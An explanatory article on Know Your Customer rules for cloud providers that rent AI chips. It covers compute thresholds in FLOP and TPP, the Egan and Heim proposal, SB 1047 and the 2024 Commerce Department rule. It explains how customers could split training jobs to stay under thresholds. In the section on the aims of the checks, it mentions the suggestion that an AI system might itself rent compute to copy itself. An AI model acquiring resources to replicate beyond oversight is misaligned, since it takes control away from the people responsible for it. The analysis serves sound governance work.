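# Know Your Customer rules for cloud providers and the control of remote access to AI chips

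## How AI chips are rented and what customer checks are

Know Your Customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers, assess the risk each one poses and, in some cases, refuse or report them. The idea comes from banking. It became more urgent after October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, because companies that cannot buy these chips can often rent them instead.

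An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that performs many simple calculations at once. Training a large AI model takes thousands of these chips working together for weeks. Few organisations want to buy, house, power and cool so many, so most rent them. The chips stay in the owner's data centre and the customer uses them over the internet, possibly from another continent. This is called remote access. A cloud provider is any company that rents out computing power in this way, from Amazon to a small firm with a few racks of GPUs.

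### Renting a machine and using a finished model

A customer of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) gets the use of a machine, or a share of one, and decides what to run on it. A ChatGPT user also uses AI chips in a distant data centre, but can do with them only what OpenAI's software allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, based its definition of IaaS on the customer's freedom to choose software. The definition, in a proposed rule on customer identification called *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covers processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which the customer can run "software that is not predefined", including those offered as free trials.

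Only IaaS customers can train a new model from scratch, so proposals for customer checks concentrate on IaaS. The boundary between IaaS and other services is not always clear. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) excludes access to ready-made models from its scheme but includes some services that come with more of the provider's own software, if the customer still has enough freedom in how to use the hardware.

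The official definition also covers much more than AI. BIS acknowledged that it would cover content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, and the services that translate web addresses into numerical ones. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group of internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition "lacks a coherent and rational scope".

### One rental, from sign-up to bill

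Suppose a start-up wants 64 Nvidia H200 chips for two weeks, to adapt a language model to legal documents.

To rent AI chips, a customer first opens an account with a cloud provider. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked what information providers collect at this point. According to BIS's summary of the replies, there was no uniform practice, though providers normally collected an email address and a means of payment. Providers' systems also log the customer's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), device type and time of access. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that US providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced chips.

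Next the start-up picks its hardware. AI chips usually sit eight to a server, so 64 chips means eight servers connected by a fast network. The provider's scheduling software finds free machines and provides them in one of two forms. With virtual servers, a layer of the provider's software sits between the customer and the hardware, and can divide one physical machine among several customers. With "bare metal", the customer gets the whole machine and installs everything on it, including the operating system, but the provider still controls the network.

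The start-up copies its code and data onto the servers and starts the job. An ordinary processor in each server sends small programs to the AI chips, the chips multiply large tables of numbers, and the servers pass results to one another. The provider can observe electricity use and network traffic, and it has reason to monitor both to keep the hardware working properly. It does not normally look at the code or data, so it has no direct way to know that the job concerns legal documents. It also has no direct way to know that the job involves AI, since people use these chips for graphics and scientific simulation too.

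After two weeks the start-up shuts the servers down. The provider bills it for 64 chips × 14 days × 24 hours = 21,504 chip-hours and rents the machines to the next customer.

Heim and colleagues categorized the information that cloud providers hold, using conversations with providers and the privacy policies of six large and small providers. The table summarizes their findings.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
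| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, billing address, card details, IP address, device | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly, or not at all |
| Power consumption, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
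| Code, data, training settings | No | Already hidden |

The provider knows very well how much computing a customer has used, because its own equipment measures usage and its income depends on that measurement. But it relies largely on what the customer typed in to know who they are, and it doesn't know what the computing is for unless the customer volunteers this or the provider infers it from signs such as power consumption. The findings date from 2023 and early 2024 and rest partly on what companies chose to publish about themselves, so they may make the less careful firms look better than they are.

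### Who rents out the chips

The largest clouds, or "hyperscalers", include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, along with Alibaba and Tencent in China. AI chips are one of hundreds of computing products they rent out. Other firms, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Fluidstack, specialise in GPUs. Some of these specialists have grown large, but others are small companies with one data centre and few clients.

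Resellers buy capacity from a cloud and sell it on. If the start-up had rented its 64 chips through a reseller, the cloud that owns them would have the reseller's name and payment details on file and might never learn that the start-up exists. It would record the chip-hours accurately, but under the reseller's account. BIS proposed its rule partly because foreign resellers might not track who their customers are, which would leave little for investigators to collect with a court order. The proposal treats US resellers as providers. i2Coalition complained that the proposed definition of a provider "ignores market realities on customer information access".

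Owners of idle GPUs can also rent them to strangers by the hour through marketplaces such as Vast.ai. The marketplace handles the account and payment while the owner runs the machine, so information that a hyperscaler holds in one place may be split between two parties. This is probably a minor gap for the largest training runs at present. Heim and colleagues note that training a large system requires chips in the same location, and machines scattered among many owners suit smaller jobs better.

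Some AI developers use only their own data centres, so there is no outside provider to check them as customers. Egan and Heim suggested that such companies might have to monitor their own use and keep records of it.

### Processing speed and total computation

US chip rules measure speed in total processing performance (TPP), a unit from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses:

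TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840. It runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000.

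The measure dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An earlier version also multiplied bits by trillions of operations per second, but companies complained that "operation" was undefined, and BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. TPP describes a single chip, so for a group of chips, an applicant for an export licence adds up the TPP of each one, according to the text of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The start-up's 64 chips have a combined TPP of about 1.01 million.

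TPP tells us how fast the chips can go, and nothing about how long anyone ran them. The size of a training run is a quantity of work, and the unit for that is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. (FLOPS, or FLOP/s, usually means operations per second, which is a speed again.) A provider can get from its bill to an upper limit on FLOP with one multiplication:

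21,504 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion operations per second ≈ 7.7 × 10²² FLOP

Real jobs run below peak speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% of peak, the start-up's run would use about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP. It is also impossible to tell from the total alone how the customer divided it up. The same chip-hours could have gone into one training run, a dozen small ones, or answering questions from the users of a finished model.

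If the start-up had rented 128 chips for one week, the FLOP would have been the same and the TPP would have doubled. If it had kept its 64 chips for a year, the TPP would have stayed the same and the FLOP would have grown 26-fold. A TPP limit therefore restricts how much hardware a customer can use at one time, but a customer can stay under it and still do a great deal of computation by renting for longer. A FLOP limit also covers long rentals, but only if somebody keeps a running total.

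### Know Your Customer in banking

Banks have followed KYC rules for decades to help stop money laundering and terrorist financing, with mixed success. The rules impose four duties. A bank must identify the customer and, for a company, its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. It must verify this information, for instance against a passport or a company register, and then monitor the account for activity that does not fit the customer. It must also report some transactions to the authorities, which in the United States means suspicious ones and any cash transaction above $10,000. Customers who seem riskier get closer scrutiny, called enhanced due diligence, which Heim and colleagues say can go as far as commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. Fixed thresholds encourage evasion, and some customers split one large deposit into several small ones, a practice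 called structuring.

A cloud provider would have the same duties as a bank, but for chip-hours instead of money. Customers could also try structuring, by spreading one job over several clouds. Regulators would have fewer firms to supervise, since Heim and colleagues observe that far fewer providers can host the training of a leading model than there are banks. But a bank can usually see where a payment went, while a cloud provider sees that a customer used 21,504 chip-hours and has to guess what they were used for.

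### What the checks are for

Governments and researchers have proposed three aims for KYC in the cloud. The original aim was to catch cyberattackers who rent servers, and it did not involve AI. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US clouds for this purpose. According to BIS, attackers rent American machines, use them to steal data or spy, and move to new ones before investigators catch up. A verified name on the account would give investigators a starting point. When the department first asked for comments, some respondents predicted that attackers would be savvy enough to get around any identity check.

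Another aim is to deny computing power to rival states, above all China. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that cloud access had left a gap in the chip controls, since Chinese companies could use restricted chips remotely without formal oversight. They nevertheless advised against a blanket ban, because a provider can measure a tenant's use and cut it off at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip or control what its owner does with it. Until November 2026, US law required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to a company headquartered in China, but generally not to let that company use the same chip in a third country's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to send such chips to data centres that will supply Chinese companies with a significant volume of computing power.

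The remaining aim is to show governments who is training the most capable models. Training at that scale uses so much computing power that the provider is bound to notice, even if the customer tells nobody else. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, called for US providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Egan and Heim wanted the government to have information about domestic developers as well, partly to check whether leading companies were keeping their voluntary safety commitments. They also suggested that a customer might be an AI system trying to acquire more computing power, for example to copy itself, and thought that providers should make sure each account belongs to a legitimate legal entity.

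These aims require checks on different kinds of customers. A cyberattacker may need only one cheap server for an afternoon, so a check meant to catch attackers has to cover nearly every account, including free trials. A Chinese developer of large models needs thousands of chips and may rent them through a subsidiary with an unremarkable name, so the hard part is tracing who owns the customer. The company training the most capable model may well be American and willing to identify itself, so a scheme that verifies only foreigners, as BIS proposed in 2024, would not cover it.

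## Choosing which customers to check and at how much computing power

A government that wants cloud providers to check their customers has to decide which services the rule covers, whether it applies to domestic customers, and how much computing power a customer can rent before the checks begin. The right choices depend on what the government wants the checks to achieve.

| Aim | Services | Customers | Size of account |
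| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catching cyberattackers | All IaaS | Foreign, or everyone | Any, including free trials |
| Denying computing power to rival states | AI chips | Everyone, at least until ownership is clear | Medium and large |
| Seeing who trains the most capable models | AI chips in large clusters | Everyone | Very large |

BIS's 2024 proposal grew out of the effort to catch cyberattackers and covers foreign customers of every IaaS product. Checking everyone who rents space for a website would be expensive and would reveal almost nothing relevant to AI.

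Limiting the rule to foreign customers saves less work than one might expect, because the provider must still run some check on every customer to find out who is foreign.

A threshold exempts small customers, so the scheme misses whatever they do. Egan and Heim noted that some models that raise concerns about chemical weapons need little computing power, but they accepted this gap because they thought monitoring everyone who trains a small model would produce too much information to be useful. They suggested light checks across all IaaS, under President Trump's 2021 order, and thorough checks for customers above a high threshold.

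### Egan and Heim's proposal

Their 2023 scheme sets the threshold in total FLOP. They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time, and having government and industry review the threshold regularly. The provider would keep a running total for each customer and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold before completing the checks would lose access.

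The checks resemble a bank's. A company would supply proof of incorporation, its registered address and the names of its directors, along with the birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of its beneficial owners. US financial rules define a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. The provider would compare all this with government registers, ask in general terms what the computing is for, and look into anyone the customer sublets the computing to. It would then watch for use that doesn't match the customer's account, such as signs of training from a customer that had said it was only running a finished model.

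Providers would report customers who match a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. Possible grounds include being on the Entity List (foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods), having money from an unclear source, or requesting far more computing power than leading models need. Some of the suggested signs are weak. For example, flagging customers because a director is affiliated with a research institute in a "country of concern" might catch many ordinary scientists.

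Reporting a customer would not automatically mean refusing them service. Egan and Heim wanted to prohibit above-threshold service only to organisations on the Entity List that had no licence. They wanted to use the scheme to learn more about other Chinese customers before restricting them.

A new AI unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to suspend a customer. Egan and Heim also wanted real fines, and possibly rewards for whistleblowers, because few banks had complied with their reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry, as did evasion by customers.

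Because customers could move to clouds in countries without such rules, the United States would also have to persuade other governments to adopt them. Egan and Heim would begin with Japan and Europe, which hosts about a quarter of the world's data centres. In the longer run they wanted an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The United States could back up its diplomacy by threatening to withhold chips.

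### How many chips a FLOP threshold represents

President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The arithmetic that turned the start-up's bill into FLOP also works in reverse. An Nvidia H100, the predecessor of the H200, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation (the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves), one chip-hour yields:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

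Dividing 10²⁶ by this gives about 70 million chip-hours, or about 32,500 chips running continuously for 90 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the job would cost about $140 million.

The provider knows the chip-hours exactly but usually has to guess the utilisation. At 30% utilisation the same job takes 94 million chip-hours, and at 50% it takes 56 million. Training with 8-bit numbers can also about double the operations per hour, and the provider can't tell from the bill which number format the customer used.

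Proposed thresholds vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which give figures. These four would prohibit training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and three of them would also require licensing or monitoring above thresholds between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP. The lowest of these thresholds would cover a training run as large as the 64-chip start-up's two-week job (3.1 × 10²² FLOP).

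| Total FLOP | H100-hours at 40% utilisation | H100s needed for 90 days | Where the figure appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | 7,000 | 3 or 4 | Lowest proposed level for licensing or monitoring |
| 10²⁴ | 700,000 | 325 | Lowest proposed prohibition |
| 10²⁵ | 7 million | 3,250 | EU AI Act, for extra duties on developers |
| 10²⁶ | 70 million | 32,500 | President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked |
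| 10²⁷ | 700 million | 325,000 | Highest proposed prohibition |

All of these limit total work. The US licence rule of November 2026 limits speed instead, at a combined TPP of 12 million.

### Whether a threshold still affects few customers

Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect only a small number of customers at a small number of providers. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, and only a handful of models had used as much computation. A customer spending that much negotiates with the provider's sales team, so the provider knows about the job in advance. They also expected a wide gap between the leading developers and everyone else, with hardly anyone near the threshold. The cost would fall on companies that could afford it, and Egan and Heim hoped to avoid the burden on finance, where US institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in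 2022.

The customers who use the most computing power still seem to be few, and they don't place orders for 32,500 chips by credit card. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a commentary on one of the 2026 bills, estimates that about five developers would fall into the bill's highest tier. There are also few suppliers, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google holding 65% of the world's cloud market, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). But a provider hardly needs an identity check to recognise a famous AI company that has signed a nine-figure contract, so for such customers the scheme would be useful mainly for its records and reports.

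A fixed threshold covers more developers as training runs grow. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that the computation used for training was doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of 8 to 64 in three years, so a threshold set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would now be far below the leading models and would catch many developers behind them. The government could keep the number of customers covered small by raising the threshold.

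Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold instead. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in late 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in late 2026, and a government that still wanted to know about models that capable would have to lower its threshold by a factor of eight. The government therefore has to choose between covering only the largest training runs, which keeps the number of customers small, and covering every model above a fixed level of danger, which brings in more customers each year.

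Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that could be raised or lowered. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest testing models on a broad range of tasks and adjusting the threshold when a model matches the previous best with less computation. In practice, the pressure seems to be towards higher thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official increase its thresholds by regulation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which mentions no power to lower them.

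The growth of inference, the computation used to run finished models, is a bigger problem for the forecast. Egan and Heim left inference out of their proposal, but a cloud bill includes it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of one part training to four parts inference and predicts that the share of inference will grow. At that ratio, a company that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP uses another 8 × 10²⁵ to run it. Its account reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, although training used only a fifth of that. A company that runs other developers' models for many users could reach the same total without training anything. The provider must either check many more customers than Egan and Heim had in mind or find a way to tell training from inference.

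Inference can also replace some training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training may need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each answer. Based on the table above, 90 days of training would then take 325 chips instead of 32,500, and many ordinary customers rent that many. The paper points out that the existing legal thresholds do not count inference.

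### Splitting a job to stay below the threshold

If a threshold is published, customers may split up their computing use to stay below it and avoid attention. Bank customers split up transactions in the same way to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime.

If a customer divides the 32,500-chip job equally among four clouds, each provider rents out about 8,100 chips for 90 days and records 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a quarter of the threshold, too little to trigger even the 50% warning. The customer could also split the job among several accounts at one provider, each in the name of a different subsidiary.

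A customer could also stay under a threshold by spreading its work over time. The threshold has to apply to a fixed period, because if the count never restarted, a company with only 1,000 chips would cross 10²⁶ FLOP after eight years, though use that slow is not a concern. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing how much computation each cloud customer has used, perhaps only for customers above a certain number of GPU-hours in a quarter. But under a quarterly limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a customer with 32,000 chips could stay just below the limit and still do nearly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

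A training run is harder to split than a bank deposit because sending results between distant data centres slows the work down, but this protection is getting weaker. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, requires fewer updates between machines and so suits scattered hardware better. A project also includes work that is easy to split, such as preliminary experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model takes two to four times the computation of the training run itself.

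A provider can search its own records for a customer using several accounts, and Egan and Heim thought that most already do this to stop people getting around their terms of service. But if a customer runs three quarters of a job on competitors' machines, the provider cannot see that part. Egan and Heim and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* both conclude that providers would have to share information.

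US antitrust law may restrict cloud providers from sharing customer information. Companies that know one another's customers and sales volumes can more easily avoid competing on price, and three providers already dominate the cloud market. Heim and colleagues noted that American and British competition authorities were investigating ties between large cloud providers and AI developers, but they expected checks on so few customers to have little effect on competition.

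Egan and Heim cited as a precedent a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed system for sharing information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They wanted similar guidance for cloud providers, or protection in a statute. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both of their customer lists without revealing the rest. This would catch a company that used the same name at two clouds, but not one that rented through four subsidiaries with different names, unless the providers had first traced the owner and compared that name instead. Someone would still have to add up each customer's FLOP across providers. Providers could send their totals to a government office so that competitors wouldn't have to exchange data, but the government would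 then have a list of everyone who rents AI chips in large quantities.

### Domestic customers and California's SB 1047

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers should also identify domestic customers who use enough computation to train a leading model. In August 2024, the California Legislature passed a bill to that effect, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Most of the bill dealt with AI developers, but one section placed duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster, which a committee analysis for the California Assembly called "know your customer" requirements. The section applied to American and foreign customers alike.

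It applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", initially defined as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train at market rental prices. The operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and contact details, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It also had to log IP addresses and times of access, keep its records for seven years, give them to the state's Attorney General on request, and be able to shut the customer's work down promptly.

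These checks were weaker than the ones Egan and Heim had proposed. The operator had to validate the customer's information only if the customer came back for another job of that size, and did not have to identify the customer's beneficial owners. The penalty for a first violation was at most $50,000, which is 0.05% of the price of the smallest job covered.

The bill's thresholds also fitted together badly. The bill defined a computing cluster as machines with a maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, joined by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second, the same figures as in President Biden's order. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s at 989 trillion operations per second each, or about half as many if one counts 8-bit operations. The 32,500 chips in the example above fall short on either count, yet they could train a covered model in 90 days. Nvidia also advertises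 a higher speed for calculations that skip zeros, and the 32,500 chips would qualify on that figure, but the bill did not specify which speed to use. The price test also depended on rents. A 10²⁶ training run takes 70 million chip-hours, so if rents fell below $1.42 an hour, it would cost less than $100 million and no longer count, however capable the model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That criticism applies to any scheme with a FLOP threshold, but he did not object to the customer checks.

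The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bill from the previous session of Congress, had a section on oversight of frontier models, chips and IaaS. The leading bills of 2026 concentrate on developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would have the government or independent bodies evaluate advanced models and would allow the government to block dangerous ones. It mentions no checks on cloud customers. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). But if a customer splits a job among four providers, each may see too little of it to suspect misuse.

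If the duties fall only on developers, the government has to rely largely on what developers report about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU's law nor President Biden's order had set up an independent technical way to verify the computation a developer declares. A cloud provider's billing records could help verify this for developers who rent their chips, but not for those who own them.

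## What the proposed US identification rule would require of a provider

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took comments until 29 April and, as far as public records show, has not issued a final rule. No provider has had to follow the proposal, so it can be judged only from its text.

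### The two executive orders behind it

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the order directs the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who opens or keeps an account. It also lets the department restrict the accounts of foreign persons, or of people in whole countries, when they use American clouds for cyberattacks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), the department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21, but no rule followed.

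President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Executive Order 14110, revived the project and added two duties. Providers would have to make their foreign resellers check identities too, and report foreign customers who train certain large models.

Both orders draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a national emergency. President Obama declared the emergency in April 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. President Biden told Congress in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) that his AI order was a further response to it. This origin probably explains why the proposed rule exempts American customers and why its AI provisions cover only models that could help with cyberattacks.

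### Which companies and services it covers

A provider is any "US person" of any size that offers an IaaS product. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone located in the United States. The rule covers an American company's branch office in Frankfurt, which is part of the company, but not its German subsidiary, which is a separate foreign company. BIS left out foreign subsidiaries because it agreed with several commenters that covering them would go beyond the 2021 order. However, a subsidiary that resells its parent's capacity might count as a foreign reseller.

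BIS defined IaaS broadly so that the rule would cover whatever attackers use. The definition includes content delivery networks, domain name resolution, and proxy services, which hide the origin of a user's traffic by passing it through another machine. It excludes domain name registration because a registrar supplies no computing resources.

BIS did not know how many companies the proposed rule would affect and estimated between 25 and 1,837. The high estimate adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers to the 25 providers in the low estimate, though BIS noted that most of the resellers probably don't resell cloud services.

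### Deciding who is foreign

Every provider would need a written customer identification program, which would first have to determine whether each customer and each of its beneficial owners is American or foreign. As in US financial rules, a beneficial owner would be someone who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it.

A German engineer living in Boston and an American citizen living in Berlin would both count as US persons. So would a Delaware company, but if a founder in Lagos owned 30% of it, the provider would have to check the account. If that founder owned 20% and had no substantial control, and the other owners were American, the rule would not apply to the account.

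Customers have an obvious reason to claim to be American, and the proposal requires "reasonable due diligence" about anyone who does, but it is vague about what that involves. The preamble that BIS published with the rule describes collecting the same basic information from everyone and verifying only the foreigners. The rule itself, which the policy database AGORA keeps as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), requires the full list only from foreign customers and foreign owners, and lets each provider decide what to ask of the rest. An attacker with a stolen American identity would therefore try to get into the less heavily checked group, and BIS asked commenters whether the information would be enough to tell the groups apart.

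### What the provider would collect and verify

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to obtain the following.

| Item | From an individual | From a company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Full legal name | Business name and every other name it trades under |
| Address | Home or business street address | Principal place of business |
| Place of use | Where the customer will use the service | The same |
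| Legal status and owners | Not applicable | Country or state of incorporation, names of beneficial owners |
| Payment | Means and source, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet | The same |
| Contact | Email address and telephone number | The same |
| Access | IP addresses, with the date and time of each access | The same |

Foreign beneficial owners would have to supply the same information about themselves. Providers already ask for or log most of this. The main additions are the names of owners and the duty to check the information. BIS left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too much work and was unnecessary.

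The provider must then verify the customer's identity well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It can use documents, other methods or both. The proposal doesn't list acceptable documents or methods for detecting forgeries. Each provider would choose these in its own program, based on the risks of its products and customers. If the usual methods fail to verify a company's identity or leave it in doubt, the provider must be ready to investigate the individuals behind the company, including those who sign on its behalf.

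A customer who fails verification does not automatically lose service. The program has to state when the provider will refuse an account, on what terms a customer may use one while checks continue, when the provider will close it, and how a legitimate customer can correct a mistake. In the interim, the provider may restrict the customer's permissions and monitor the account more closely. Allowing this interim use is hard to reconcile with the requirement to verify customers before opening the account, and BIS asked commenters whether it should allow any access before verification succeeds. The answer is important to the rule's original purpose because an attacker may need a server for only a few hours.

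After sign-up, the provider would re-check its information periodically and require customers to report new beneficial owners.

### Records and annual certification

The provider would have to keep the identifying information, a copy or description of each document, the results of its checks and an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancy. It would have to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closes or last uses the account, compared with seven years under California's SB 1047. Only employees who need the records could see them, and the provider would have to protect them by encryption or other means.

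The provider would send the Commerce Department a certification form each year, but would not routinely send these files. The form would describe the provider's verification methods and its tools for detecting cyberattacks and large training runs, give its numbers of customers and employees, and name every foreign reseller.

The most revealing part is probably the number of foreign accounts that the provider has failed to verify. For each, the provider would have to give the date it opened the account, its plan for completing the checks and the date on which it will cut the customer off if the checks fail. It would also have to explain how it will stop those customers from signing up again. A provider could be lax about access before the checks are complete, but it would have to report the extent of this to the department.

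A new provider would have to file its first form before serving any foreign customer. BIS could demand the written program with ten days' notice, order changes, assess compliance or request an audit. BIS expected to give existing providers up to a year to comply.

### Duties for foreign resellers

The US government has little direct authority over resellers in other countries, so the proposed rule would reach them through the American companies that supply them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), a law firm's analysis, stresses that US providers would be responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance as well as their own.

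Each foreign reseller would need an identification program that meets the same standards for verification and records. The American provider would collect and file the information for the reseller's annual certification. If evidence showed that a reseller had no working program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent attacks, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. The provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days of learning that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

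The provider would thus be supervising a reseller whose customers it normally cannot see. It could read the reseller's written program, but a reseller with a good program on paper may still check its customers carelessly. The provider would also lose revenue if it acted on its suspicions. BIS asked commenters how hard it would be to investigate resellers and end contracts with them, which suggests it saw the difficulty.

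### The exemption for abuse-prevention programmes

A provider could avoid the identification and certification duties by setting up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" and persuading the Commerce Department that it works. The provider would draw up a list of red flags for suspicious behaviour and identities, such as unusual account activity or a complaint from a victim of identity theft, then monitor for them and respond. Responses would range from contacting the customer to closing the account, though the provider could decide that no response is warranted. The board or a senior manager would have to approve the programme.

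Before granting an exemption, the department would consult the heads of defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence. It would consider whether the programme suited the provider's size, how well it detected abuse and how closely it oversaw resellers. Helping police investigations and joining an industry consortium that shares data on threats would count in the provider's favour. The department could revoke an exemption at any time.

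Monitoring for abuse could well work better than identity checks against cyberattackers, because an attacker with a convincing false identity still eventually has to act in ways that monitoring could detect. It does much less for the other aims of KYC. Monitoring would not flag a Chinese developer for training a language model on rented chips, and an exempt provider might never ask who owns the developer. BIS partly addressed this gap by still requiring exempt providers to report large training runs. Those reports must name the customer's beneficial owners, so even an exempt provider would need to identify its largest foreign AI customers.

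### Special measures against persons and countries

Under the proposed rule, the Secretary of Commerce could use "special measures" to prohibit accounts or attach conditions to them, even for customers who pass identification. One kind would apply to foreign persons with a pattern of using American clouds for cyberattacks, or of supplying services to those who do. The other would apply to everyone in a foreign country where a significant number of people do either.

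Before acting against a country, the Secretary would consider how many attacks come from it and whether it has a treaty to help US investigators. The Secretary would also have to weigh the harm to legitimate business and to the competitiveness of US providers. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the department published an extension.

The proposal is inconsistent about when a measure would take effect. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security sets the date at 30 days after publication in the Federal Register. In the rule's text, as AGORA reproduces it, the Secretary imposes the measure immediately, but providers do not have to act on it for 180 days. Either delay would give a named attacker ample time to move to an account under another name. A measure against a whole country would be harder to evade, but it would also affect every ordinary business there.

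The measures also concern cyberattacks, so training a powerful model would not in itself be grounds for cutting off a Chinese AI company. The Secretary would need to find that the company, or enough people in China, had a pattern of involvement in cyberattacks.

### Reports on foreign training runs

A provider would have to report any deal with a foreign customer that leads, or could lead, to the training of a large AI model whose abilities would be useful for cyberattacks. The listed capabilities include finding software vulnerabilities, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and generating disinformation. Nobody can know when signing a contract what a model will be able to do, so the proposal relies on technical conditions, which may include the amount of computing power used in training.

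The proposed rule did not set a numerical threshold for the reporting duty. The Commerce Department was to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as technology advanced. President Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. This arrangement would have let the department adjust the threshold quickly, but it left companies to comment on a reporting duty without knowing which customers it would cover.

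The duty to report depends on what the provider knows. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a provider cannot avoid the duty by deliberately not looking. But a provider that honestly fails to notice a training run does not have to report it. The proposal gives several examples of reportable deals. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer, pays partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train a large model. In another, a job starts out too small to report but later grows large enough that the provider must report it.

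The report would identify the customer in the same detail as the account records and give the training run's estimated number of operations, start and end dates, and type of AI chip. It would also describe how the trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) are protected from theft, and any serious breaches in the previous four years. A cloud provider knows the chip type from its own records but would have to ask the customer about much of the rest.

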